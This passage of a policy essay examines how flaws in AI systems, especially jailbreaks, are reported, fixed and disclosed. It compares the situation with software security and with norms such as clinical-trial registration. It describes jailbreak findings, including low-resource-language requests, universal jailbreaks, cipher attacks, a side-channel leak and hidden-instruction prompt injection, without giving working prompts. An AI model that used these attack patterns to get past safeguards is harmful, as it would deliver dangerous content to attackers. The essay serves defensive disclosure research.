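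The best explanation is that companies face few consequences for refusing. Facebook turned down an institute and more than 200 researchers, and nobody could penalize it. No AI company paid a fine for ignoring the 2024 letter. This explanation can become empty, because one can say after any refusal that the consequences must have been small. A fairer test is whether the same companies concede more when refusing would have worse consequences.

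OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, which committed them not to retaliate against the evaluators they admit. American researchers had asked them for a similar promise a year earlier, and only OpenAI had taken any step toward one. Unlike the researchers' letter, the code gave the companies a convenient way to comply with a law that carries fines. The comparison is imperfect because the European promise covers fewer people and fewer kinds of flaws, which makes it easier to accept. Legal pressure also doesn't work on every company, since Meta refused to sign.

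Embarrassment is a weaker pressure and seems to produce smaller changes. OpenAI widened its safe harbor when it was about to appear in a published comparison with its competitors. In the transparency index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can get a company to copy its competitors' policies but probably not to go much further. It may not work at all on companies that don't mind coming last. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 points each.

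Customers can also give companies a reason to be open. The three highest scores in the index went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants evidence about them before it buys. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, already allowed stress testing when the 2024 letter came out. People who use a chatbot at home rarely choose it for its policy on outside research, so the companies that serve them have less reason to offer a good policy.

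## Whether a reported AI flaw can be fixed, and by whom

A company that welcomes reports must also be able to act on them, and in software it usually can. A programmer rewrites the faulty lines, and the flaw disappears from every machine that installs the update. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows them 120 days to fix a flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

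AI companies can fix some flaws quickly. US government testers found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which are easier to fix than flaws in a model's own behavior.

### No faulty line to rewrite

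Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behavior line by line, so there may be no single part to replace. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warned in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

It can even be hard to tell whether a flaw is still there. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time, and whoever finds a flaw has to report how often it occurs. The researcher with the Zulu requests got answers to 11 of her 200, or 5.5%. If her requests were typical of their kind, the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. Suppose the company then strengthens its safeguards, sends 200 new requests and gets no harmful answers. If 1.5% of such requests still got through, the company would have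 a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers in its test, and an attacker who sent 200 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Organizers of a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 handled flaws that appear only some of the time by asking for statistically valid reports and having an independent panel settle disputes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a flaw must reproduce at least half the time and be fixable through a clear set of steps to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. The cutoff saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but a flaw that works one time in ten may still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. The bounty also excludes flaws that are already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), so it pays nothing for them even if they are difficult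 to fix.

### What a partial fix costs

Anthropic's June 2026 fix for Claude Fable 5 was partial. After the US government restricted the model over a technique that Amazon researchers had reported, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

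The repair did little to keep the capability from attackers, because other models already had it. Amazon's report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce it too, including models from OpenAI and China's Moonshot. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone, which gave it an unusually strong reason to hurry, but it still took more than two weeks to bring the model back. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

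Government tests support that judgment so far. Britain's AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved during 2025 but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In 2026 the institute took only hours to find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, *Policy Pulse* reported in July.

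Some flaws last because nobody tries very hard to fix them. *Dark LLMs* (2025) reports that a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months before it was tested still worked on many leading models. The team developed a broader version and reported it to several companies. Some did not reply, and others said such flaws were outside the scope of their bug bounty programs.

Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure program by saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both found jailbreaks in leading models, disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. But they also mention that research by one of them found tens to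 hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A company can probably block a jailbreak it knows about fairly quickly, as Anthropic did, and still have many more to find.

All of this assumes the company runs the model on its own computers, where one new filter protects every user. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can publish a safer version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can train it further or run it without a filter. After a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a capable Chinese model with downloadable weights, *Policy Pulse* warned in May 2026 that disclosure now has to take account of modified copies nobody controls. The businesses running those copies could add their own safeguards, but a finder rarely knows who they are.

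### Whether publishing helps attackers more

If nobody can fully repair a flaw, publishing it may help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

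They start by asking how much a publication helps attackers. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Defenders gain if the finding is new to them, if more people start working on a solution, if a good solution exists and if it can spread easily.

Software does well by these standards. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, too. Mechanical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

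Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often hard to fix because it tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Defenders may also learn less from a publication than outsiders do, since companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers who could have made the discovery themselves. They tentatively concluded that publication would make people less safe in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

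They were writing about AI research that others could misuse, such as a better text generator, not about reports of flaws in a company's chatbot. They also left out other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account. Their test gives mixed results for jailbreaks. Disclosure favors attackers in that anyone can paste in a working prompt and the fix is usually partial. But a company that hosts its own model can impose a fix on everyone at once, and attackers can find many jailbreaks without help. Their argument is much stronger for models with released weights, because no central fix is possible.

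Others wanted to keep the disclosure approach used for software. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing disclosure policies to machine learning because too many organizations adopt these systems without knowing their weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute said bounties for getting past AI safeguards could help the way disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

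CSET agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe that AI flaws are hard to patch, but draws the opposite conclusion. If vendors can't secure their systems, users have to protect themselves, so finders should inform users as well as vendors and give higher priority to working demonstrations.

Warning people about a flaw is good advice when the user is the likely victim. For example, a hospital that learns its AI assistant follows instructions hidden in documents can stop giving it outside documents. But if the user is the attacker, a warning is of little use to the potential victims. People can't protect themselves from a bomb by knowing that a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions in Zulu.

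CSET also argued that attacks on machine learning were brittle and had caused little disruption outside the laboratory, which made demonstrations seem fairly safe to publish. That argument has become harder to defend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. These reports show that attackers want jailbreaks, but not how many they got from published research.

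*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) compared 54 papers on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. Half had released their code or prompts, and the rest had withheld them. Among peer-reviewed papers, 40% had released something, compared with 68% of preprints. The researchers who withheld material took no other concrete precaution.

### One flaw, many companies

People who find transferable flaws also have to work out whom to tell. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel flaw, which leaks information through the way a system operates rather than through its answers. The researchers notified 28 language model providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defenses in place. Other companies declined to fix the flaw, and several never replied despite repeated follow-ups.

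Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

A contract with one AI company can stop a researcher from warning another about a shared flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks come with nondisclosure agreements, which don't clearly allow a finder to tell another developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic gives researchers more freedom with less dangerous flaws. Its policy on ordinary vulnerabilities lets them report similar ones in other services and states that Anthropic "will never attempt to restrict such disclosure". Its newer program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 also lets finders tell other vendors.

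Companies could pass reports to one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that model developers need a process for disclosing risks and remedies to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since brokered an agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much these companies use the agreement.

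### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The most thorough study of reporting is *FLARE-AI*, for which Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including people who find flaws and people who receive the reports. They identified five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find, and their rules are unclear. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports and nine allow public disclosure, but researchers often couldn't tell which did.
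- Each system accepts different flaws and sorts them differently. Google, for example, lists four kinds of prompt attack and accepts only three in its security program.
- The forms collect different information. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and the form for MITRE's ATLAS project has 53, yet most forms don't ask which version of a model the finder used or how she reached it.
- Reports rarely travel. Eight systems have a process for sharing them with other organizations, but there is little evidence that developers tell their competitors.
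- Only one system, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on reports that involve child sexual abuse images.

The third and fourth problems together create a lot of paperwork. Suppose a researcher discovers that instructions hidden in a web page can take over AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that someone has already used them to steal data. She wants to tell all three companies, along with CERT/CC and MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI systems.

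| Recipient | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 |
| Google's AI vulnerability program | 8 or 9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 |
| CERT/CC | 13 |
| MITRE | 15 |
| All five forms | 45 or 46 |
| The shared FLARE-AI form | 6 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the saving, because she could paste the same description into several forms. Six fields are also the minimum, and the people who have to reproduce the flaw would want more. Still, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

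### How the shared form works

In response, Longpre and colleagues built a website, also called FLARE-AI. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, an approach the group took from a paper it published in 2025. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intentions use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the last question is yes, the site stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the site treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next.

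The Zulu researcher would answer that nobody has been hurt yet but someone could misuse the flaw. She would name the chatbot, describe what she did and add as much detail as she liked, up to about 30 fields. The site would then suggest recipients, such as the developer, CERT/CC and public databases. She could send the report through the site to those she chose, or download it and send it herself. The report comes in a standard format that other organizations' computers can read. By default the site keeps no copy, so that it doesn't build up a store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

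Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. Some terms were ambiguous, and the researchers couldn't answer "unknown" or explain the files they uploaded. The designers fixed these problems. After the wider consultation, they also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

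These sessions helped find faults in the form, but they don't show that using the form gets more flaws reported or fixed, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Most of the people they consulted were from North American and European organizations.

Delivering reports is the other weak point. CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD and several AI developers helped shape the system, and several of them promised to connect to it. But when Zhu and colleagues released it on July 1, 2026, they called it a demo and said that reports went directly to only a few organizations. The system connects to CERT/CC's platform, among others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and other affected businesses.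 They can also add the flaw to the catalog that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organizations subscribe to the reports they need. Meta, for example, could follow reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models. Subscriptions could matter a good deal for released weights, since no finder can list everyone who runs a copy. A business that ran Llama could presumably follow the same reports and learn of a flaw even if the finder didn't know the business existed.

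The US government launched a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026. The law firm Steptoe says it is designed to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, so it isn't an obvious place to send a jailbreak.

### A deadline when there is no full fix

Researchers who expect no complete repair have departed from the 90-day custom in very different ways.

Some researchers delay publication without setting a date. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its researchers reported a jailbreak to Anthropic in April 2026 and again in May, and got no meaningful feedback. OpenAI thanked them and passed their report to the responsible teams. The researchers are withholding their findings for now because such flaws are "inherently complex to fix". This is considerate, but without a deadline, a company can avoid publication by never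 fixing the flaw.

Company policies can also delay the publication of flaws that are hard to fix. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, but only after the flaw has been fixed for at least 30 days, so reports of unfixed flaws won't be published automatically. When Anthropic reports flaws to other companies, it sets deadlines but reserves the right to adjust them for repairs of "exceptional" complexity, which might include repairs for many jailbreaks.

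The opposite approach is to publish without telling the company. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a researcher who had jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI notified none of them because the general method was already well known. The paper leaves out the exact prompts. Sending them to the companies would have taken almost no effort and might have helped the companies test their safeguards, although delaying publication of a well-known method would achieve little. Shevlane and Dafoe warn researchers against reasoning that their paper adds little to what others have published. They suggest asking what rule the researchers would want the whole field to follow.

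Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which an independent clearinghouse would tell every affected developer about a jailbreak at once, under an embargo with reasonable time to respond. Harmful outputs and full prompts would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developers fixed the flaw or the embargo ended. The clearinghouse would also publish how often it received jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

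A severity scale could help decide how long the embargo lasts. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks allows a higher rating if a flaw can't be fixed soon. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on an industry-wide version until December 21, 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum advises against relying on it before then. But a high rating could justify either more secrecy or an earlier warning, so someone would still have to choose.

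A fixed embargo seems the best of these answers, because even when a company can't remove a flaw, it can usually make it harder to exploit. Whisper Leak also suggests that a few months is long enough. The companies that wanted to act did so within about four months, and there is little reason to think another year would have persuaded those that had refused.

A finder should decide what to publish at the deadline based on who can use it. If users are the likely victims, they need enough detail to protect themselves. For a jailbreak, the public mainly needs to know how often the safeguards failed and whether the company has improved them. After 90 days, the Zulu researcher could announce that a chatbot had answered 5.5% of her dangerous requests in one language, without naming the language. She could give the prompts to CERT/CC so that someone outside the company could check whether they still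 worked.

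## What makes a disclosure norm last

A fixed embargo is useful only if people still respect it when it becomes inconvenient. Software security has kept its custom of advance notice for about three decades, even though the deadlines, the companies and most of the people have changed. Researchers who relied on free data from Facebook and Twitter lost access within a few years. Social scientists have studied why some shared rules survive, and three of their accounts lead to fairly specific predictions about AI.

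### Three accounts of durable norms

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms develop among countries. First, a few committed people persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments do, others imitate them because they want to belong and be well thought of. Eventually people stop debating the standard. Many norms never get past the first stage. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its first 20 countries, and then 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years.

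Finnemore and Sikkink found that an international norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted it. It also matters which countries adopt it. A ban on land mines needed support from countries that made or used them, such as Britain and France.

On this account, a few AI companies could start a trend if they included the ones whose models matter most. Only two of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared in early 2024, OpenAI and Cohere, offered anything to people who tested safeguards. That is slightly under a third, and the other five did not follow. But nobody knows whether a threshold for countries applies to seven companies.

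Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses people make for breaking it. The United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, which it wouldn't have done if nobody had objected to them. By this test, software had a disclosure norm by 2018, when CTS Labs felt obliged to defend giving AMD only 24 hours' notice. AI researchers who don't notify companies sometimes explain why, as *ADVERSA* does, but several companies that received the Whisper Leak report never replied. If a norm is forming in AI, it seems to put more pressure on the people who find flaws than on the companies that receive the reports.

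The philosopher Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that people follow a social norm because of what they expect from others. According to her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, enough people must know the rule and when it applies, and must prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Some people also need to think they might be punished for breaking it.

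People differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will, and they decide based on how many they think do. Suppose a researcher would wait 90 days before publishing a flaw if she thought at least 60% of her colleagues did. If 70% do but she thinks only 40% do, she'll publish early, which gives the next person another reason to do the same. Longpre and colleagues found no common practice among the AI researchers they spoke to in 2024. On this account, publishing how long researchers waited and how companies responded could strengthen the norm without any new rule.

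The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She spent weeks looking for specific rules that distinguished lasting arrangements from failures and couldn't find any. *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2008) restates the eight more general principles she settled on instead. Lasting groups had clear boundaries, shared costs in proportion to benefits and gave most of the people affected by the rules a say in them. They chose monitors who answered to the users, punished first offenses lightly and settled disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments let them organize, and large systems had several layers of organization.

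The light punishments puzzled her, because the first penalty was often too small to make cheating unprofitable. She concluded that it worked mainly by showing the offender that somebody had noticed and everyone else that somebody was checking.

Ostrom's principles predict that a disclosure norm would last longer if companies warned testers before disabling their accounts, offered a cheap appeal to someone independent, and let testers help write the rules. AI companies often do the opposite. For example, OpenAI gave a two-word reason in its email when it disabled log4j's account.

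A fishery is an imperfect comparison because an AI company owns the system, writes the rules and can see everything its users do. But companies and outside researchers do share the attention of the people who read reports, and careless reports can use it up. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI.

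### How medical journals made registration normal

A drug company could run several clinical trials and publish only the flattering ones. Registration makes this harder because researchers enter a trial in a public database before the first patient joins. People had called for registration since the 1980s, and worries about undisclosed safety problems with the drugs Paxil and Vioxx made the demand more urgent.

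In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if it was in a public registry. Trials starting in July 2005 or later had to be registered by the time they enrolled their first patient, and older trials had until September 13, 2005. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restated the rule that May, before it took effect.

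The response was immediate. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the largest registry before and after the deadline. Their count includes observational studies, which the journals' rule did not cover.

| Entries | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
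| Trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

American law already required registration, but only of trials for serious conditions conducted under a particular kind of federal application. Registrations of the companies' other studies rose from 77 to 1,348 in under five months, which is good evidence that the journals caused much of the increase. Universities and foundations reacted most sharply. They had registered very little before, and academics also need to publish.

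By April 2007 the registry had over 40,000 trials. The journal editors Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Clinical trial registration*, "Three years ago, trial registration was the exception; now it is the rule."

*Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier studies, estimated that the registered share of published randomized trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. In Japan, *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations peaked around the September 2005 registration deadline, then stayed below 40 a month for more than two years. Some of that fall was inevitable once researchers had cleared the backlog of older trials.

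Journals still publish trials that break the rule. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials that were registered late, in the wrong place or not at all. Of these, 155 were eventually published, nearly all in other journals, and 62% of the 155 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the committee's recommendations. Only 15% of the published papers disclosed the problem. When *The BMJ* asked researchers with late-registered trials whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered and 60 of them incorrectly said yes, though some may have misunderstood the question.

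These figures describe what happens to trials that break the rule, not how many trials break it. Blanco and colleagues cite recent studies in which 59% of rheumatology trials and 69% of Swiss trials were registered in advance. They also note that the committee has no way to check whether journals follow its recommendations. It used to list the journals that said they followed them, but dropped the list in April 2025 because of doubts about its accuracy.

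Bicchieri's chapter suggests in a footnote that a norm about private behavior can decay quickly once people learn how many others break it. The norm of registering clinical trials hasn't decayed this way, even though several studies have exposed breaches. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, still calls registration "a minimum best practice". But the norm has spread unevenly. *Clinical trial registration and CONSORT adherence in obstetrics and gynecology journals* found that 36 of 51 English-language journals required registration, compared with one of eight Chinese-language journals.

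### Two sources of data that researchers lost

In January 2021 Twitter gave academic researchers free access to its full archive and let them collect up to 10 million posts a month. This was probably the most generous arrangement any large social network had offered. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the following February it gave a week's notice that free access would end. The cheapest package for large-scale use soon cost about $42,000 a month, far beyond most research budgets.

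Without access to the platform's data, a researcher who had tracked hostile posts for two years could no longer extend the series, and other teams couldn't collect the same posts to check her results. Reuters reported in November 2023 that researchers had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform. The figure came largely from a survey by a coalition that campaigns for such research. Its members therefore had reason to respond, but the survey listed actual projects.

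In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed within minutes which public posts were spreading. The company let newsrooms, and later academics, use it for free. Some reporters used it to show that right-wing commentators often had the most popular links on Facebook, which embarrassed executives. In 2021 the company broke up the team that ran the tool, and CrowdTangle co-founder Brandon Silverman left. Meta closed the tool on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

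Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which has some data that CrowdTangle lacked. But researchers have to apply for access, and most newsrooms don't qualify, though academic and nonprofit institutions do. So a local newspaper reporter who had used CrowdTangle to follow an election rumor couldn't just switch to the new library.

In April 2024, several weeks before the European elections, the European Commission opened an investigation of Meta that covered, among other things, its plan to close CrowdTangle. In response, Meta set up public CrowdTangle dashboards for the elections in all 27 member states, but it still closed the tool in August.

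Neither arrangement was much of a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Researchers expected the access to continue, and many disapproved when it ended, but the companies didn't care enough about that disapproval to change course. The access was closer to a gift, and researchers had no say in how long it lasted.

### Five possible conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for a lasting disclosure norm: a precise rule, an enforcer outside the company, a benefit for those who comply, a default outcome if nobody responds, and the ability to survive changes in staff and ownership. The table compares the software and AI cases against the first four conditions.

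| Arrangement | Precise rule | Outside enforcer | Benefit to whoever complies | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Register by the first enrollment | Journals | A chance to publish | The journal won't consider the trial |
| Software deadlines | A set number of days | CERT/CC, Google and other finders | Time to repair the flaw before publication | The finder publishes |
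| CrowdTangle | No promise about how long it would last | The European Commission, late and only in part | Little for Meta | Meta can close it |
| Twitter's free access | Monthly limits, but no promise to continue | None at the time | Little for Twitter | Twitter can end it |
| White House pledge to reward flaw reports | Fairly precise | None | Good publicity | Nothing happens |
| AI companies' safe harbors | Often vague | Usually none | More reports from outsiders | The company's restrictions stay |

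Precision helps a disclosure norm last, but several precise rules have achieved little. In 2000 rain forest puppy gave vendors five working days to answer a flaw report, and ten years later Google still saw no consensus on disclosure. The White House pledge was clear enough for Wang and colleagues to score companies' compliance, but half of the signers scored zero.

A vague rule is easier to obey in name only. The trial registry required companies to name the treatment they were testing but didn't enforce specific names. In May 2005, 91% of Merck's eligible entries gave only a general description, such as "investigational drug". Zarin and colleagues found that the figure had fallen below 1% by October. An AI company could similarly claim to protect "academic" research without defining who counts as an academic.

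The cases best support the explanation that disclosure norms last when an outsider can enforce them. In the arrangements that lasted, someone other than the company could impose consequences, while in those that lapsed nobody could do so effectively. Three cases chosen partly because their outcomes were already known can't prove this, but trial registration comes close to a natural experiment, because registrations jumped at the deadline the journals had set.

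The penalty doesn't have to be severe. American law also requires many sponsors to report their trials' results, separately from registering them. The government can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, but it hadn't fined anyone in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results posted, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. A journal editor can reject an unregistered trial in a few minutes, so the threat of rejection is far more believable than the threat of a fine. This fits Ostrom's finding that small, regular penalties can sustain cooperation.

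A disclosure norm lasts only if it benefits whoever can end it. Academics gained a great deal from CrowdTangle, but Meta got mostly awkward news stories. A software vendor, by contrast, gets time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. AI companies could get the same benefit from outside testers, but they already receive many reports without promising much in return. This benefit alone is therefore unlikely to change their terms.

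A default matters most when one side can get its way by doing nothing. Most of the companies that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked for permission to test products never gave a final answer. A researcher who needs permission has to treat silence as a refusal, whereas Project Zero publishes the flaw if the vendor stays silent past its deadline. Anthropic's disclosure policy sets no time limit, which puts the burden back on the finder. Setting a date after which she could publish without a reply would be a small concession for Anthropic and would make its promise much easier to rely on.

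In these cases, whether a norm survived changes in staff and ownership depended on how many organizations held it. Surviving such changes isn't a separate condition for lasting, because it is part of what lasting means. Posts to Bugtraq stopped in 2020, but CERT/CC, Google and many vendors carried on with coordinated disclosure. The trial rule began with 11 journals, so no single editor could end it by leaving. Twitter's free access depended on one company, and the company's sale ended it.

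AI companies can withdraw their safe harbors, just as Twitter withdrew its free access. OpenAI widened its safe harbor in 2024 but now forbids "unsolicited safety testing". If 20 companies had adopted the same text, one of them could still withdraw, but it would have to explain why it was rejecting terms its competitors still accepted.

### Who could enforce a rule for AI

Conferences look like the obvious equivalent of medical journals, because AI researchers build their careers on conference papers. A conference could refuse to review a paper on a flaw in a live AI system unless the authors had told the developer by a certain date or gave a good reason for not doing so. It could also ask them when they reported the flaw, when the developer replied, and whether the company had suspended anyone. Within a few years, the published answers would show how companies treat testers, which is the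 sort of information people need, according to Bicchieri.

Security conferences already set some expectations for disclosure. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors in its calls for papers that notifying vendors 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical duties. Since 2025, USENIX Security has required every paper to discuss ethics. These expectations apply to papers on AI flaws submitted to those conferences, but many jailbreak papers go to machine-learning conferences or appear only online. As of 2026, no major machine-learning conference appears to require a fixed notice period.

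All of this binds researchers but leaves the companies' terms unchanged. Journals had power over drug companies because a published trial helps to sell a drug, but an AI company can announce a model on its own website and sell it the same day. Conferences could still refuse sponsorship from companies that punish good-faith testers, or ask company employees who submit papers to state their employer's policy. This would affect Google, whose researchers publish a lot, more than a company that publishes little. No leading conference is known to do either.

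Funders can also require grantees to follow a disclosure timetable, and can pay for lawyers when a company threatens them. Such requirements have a mixed record in medicine. *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* found all 175 trials funded by Britain's Medical Research Council in a public registry. But the council's 2013 instruction to use one particular registry exclusively had no discernible effect. Researchers may ignore a grant condition if the funder doesn't check compliance before paying.

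Insurers and customers have more leverage over companies. An insurer could charge a developer less for accepting outside reports and keeping to a repair timetable. AIUC, an American start-up, already ties insurance for AI agents to a standard that includes regular outside testing. But the insured company hires those testers, so the arrangement helps them more than it helps researchers the company did not invite. Other insurers have looked for ways to exclude AI risks from their business policies altogether, which gives developers no reason to welcome testers.

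Large customers could put disclosure terms in their contracts. A bank buying access to a model could insist that the developer adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor, answer reports within ten days and promise not to suspend testers without a warning. The three highest scorers on the transparency index sell mainly to businesses, which is somewhat encouraging. But a bank cares most about flaws that could hurt it, and it might never ask about an image generator that copies artists' work.

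Governments are the largest customers. In December 2025 the White House told federal agencies buying language models to ask vendors for a way for users to report outputs that broke its rules on political neutrality. This purchasing requirement covers the reporting of one kind of flaw and doesn't protect outside researchers. An agency could require a safe harbor for testers in the same contract, without any new law. No large customer is publicly known to have demanded this of a leading AI developer.

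### Setting a rule too soon

Some people would rather wait to set disclosure norms because, as Bicchieri notes, many norms do no good for society and are hard to get rid of once established. People may even keep following a rule that most of them privately dislike, because each assumes the others support it.

Some harmful norms could plausibly take hold in AI. If researchers got used to asking permission before every test, a company could stop unwelcome research by not answering requests, and people who tested anyway would look irresponsible even to their colleagues. The 90-day wait might also become a habit for flaws that nobody can fully repair. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has for several years asked authors in its checklist whether they respected the terms of use of the models and data they used. That question is sensible for copied data, but our Zulu researcher would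 have to admit that she had broken the chatbot's terms, and a strict reviewer might hold it against her.

Even a good rule can work against its purpose. Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, asked what an editor should do with an unregistered trial. The registration rule exists so that the public hears about every trial, yet it requires the editor to reject this one. A conference that rejected every paper whose authors had given the company too little notice would have the same problem, because it might hide a serious flaw from the public while the company and the authors knew about it.

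The medical editors reduced these risks by promising in advance to review their policy after two years. After the review, Laine and colleagues announced that the journals would accept more registries and extend the rule to early-stage trials, which had been exempt. Project Zero has also revised its deadline several times while still holding vendors to one. A conference could adopt a 90-day rule for AI flaws in the same way, with exceptions for urgent warnings and a set date for reviewing the results.

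Delaying a disclosure norm also has a drawback, because companies are already setting expectations through their terms of service. If researchers and conferences put off choosing one until everyone understands AI flaws better, students entering the field will first learn the companies' rule, which is not to test without permission.
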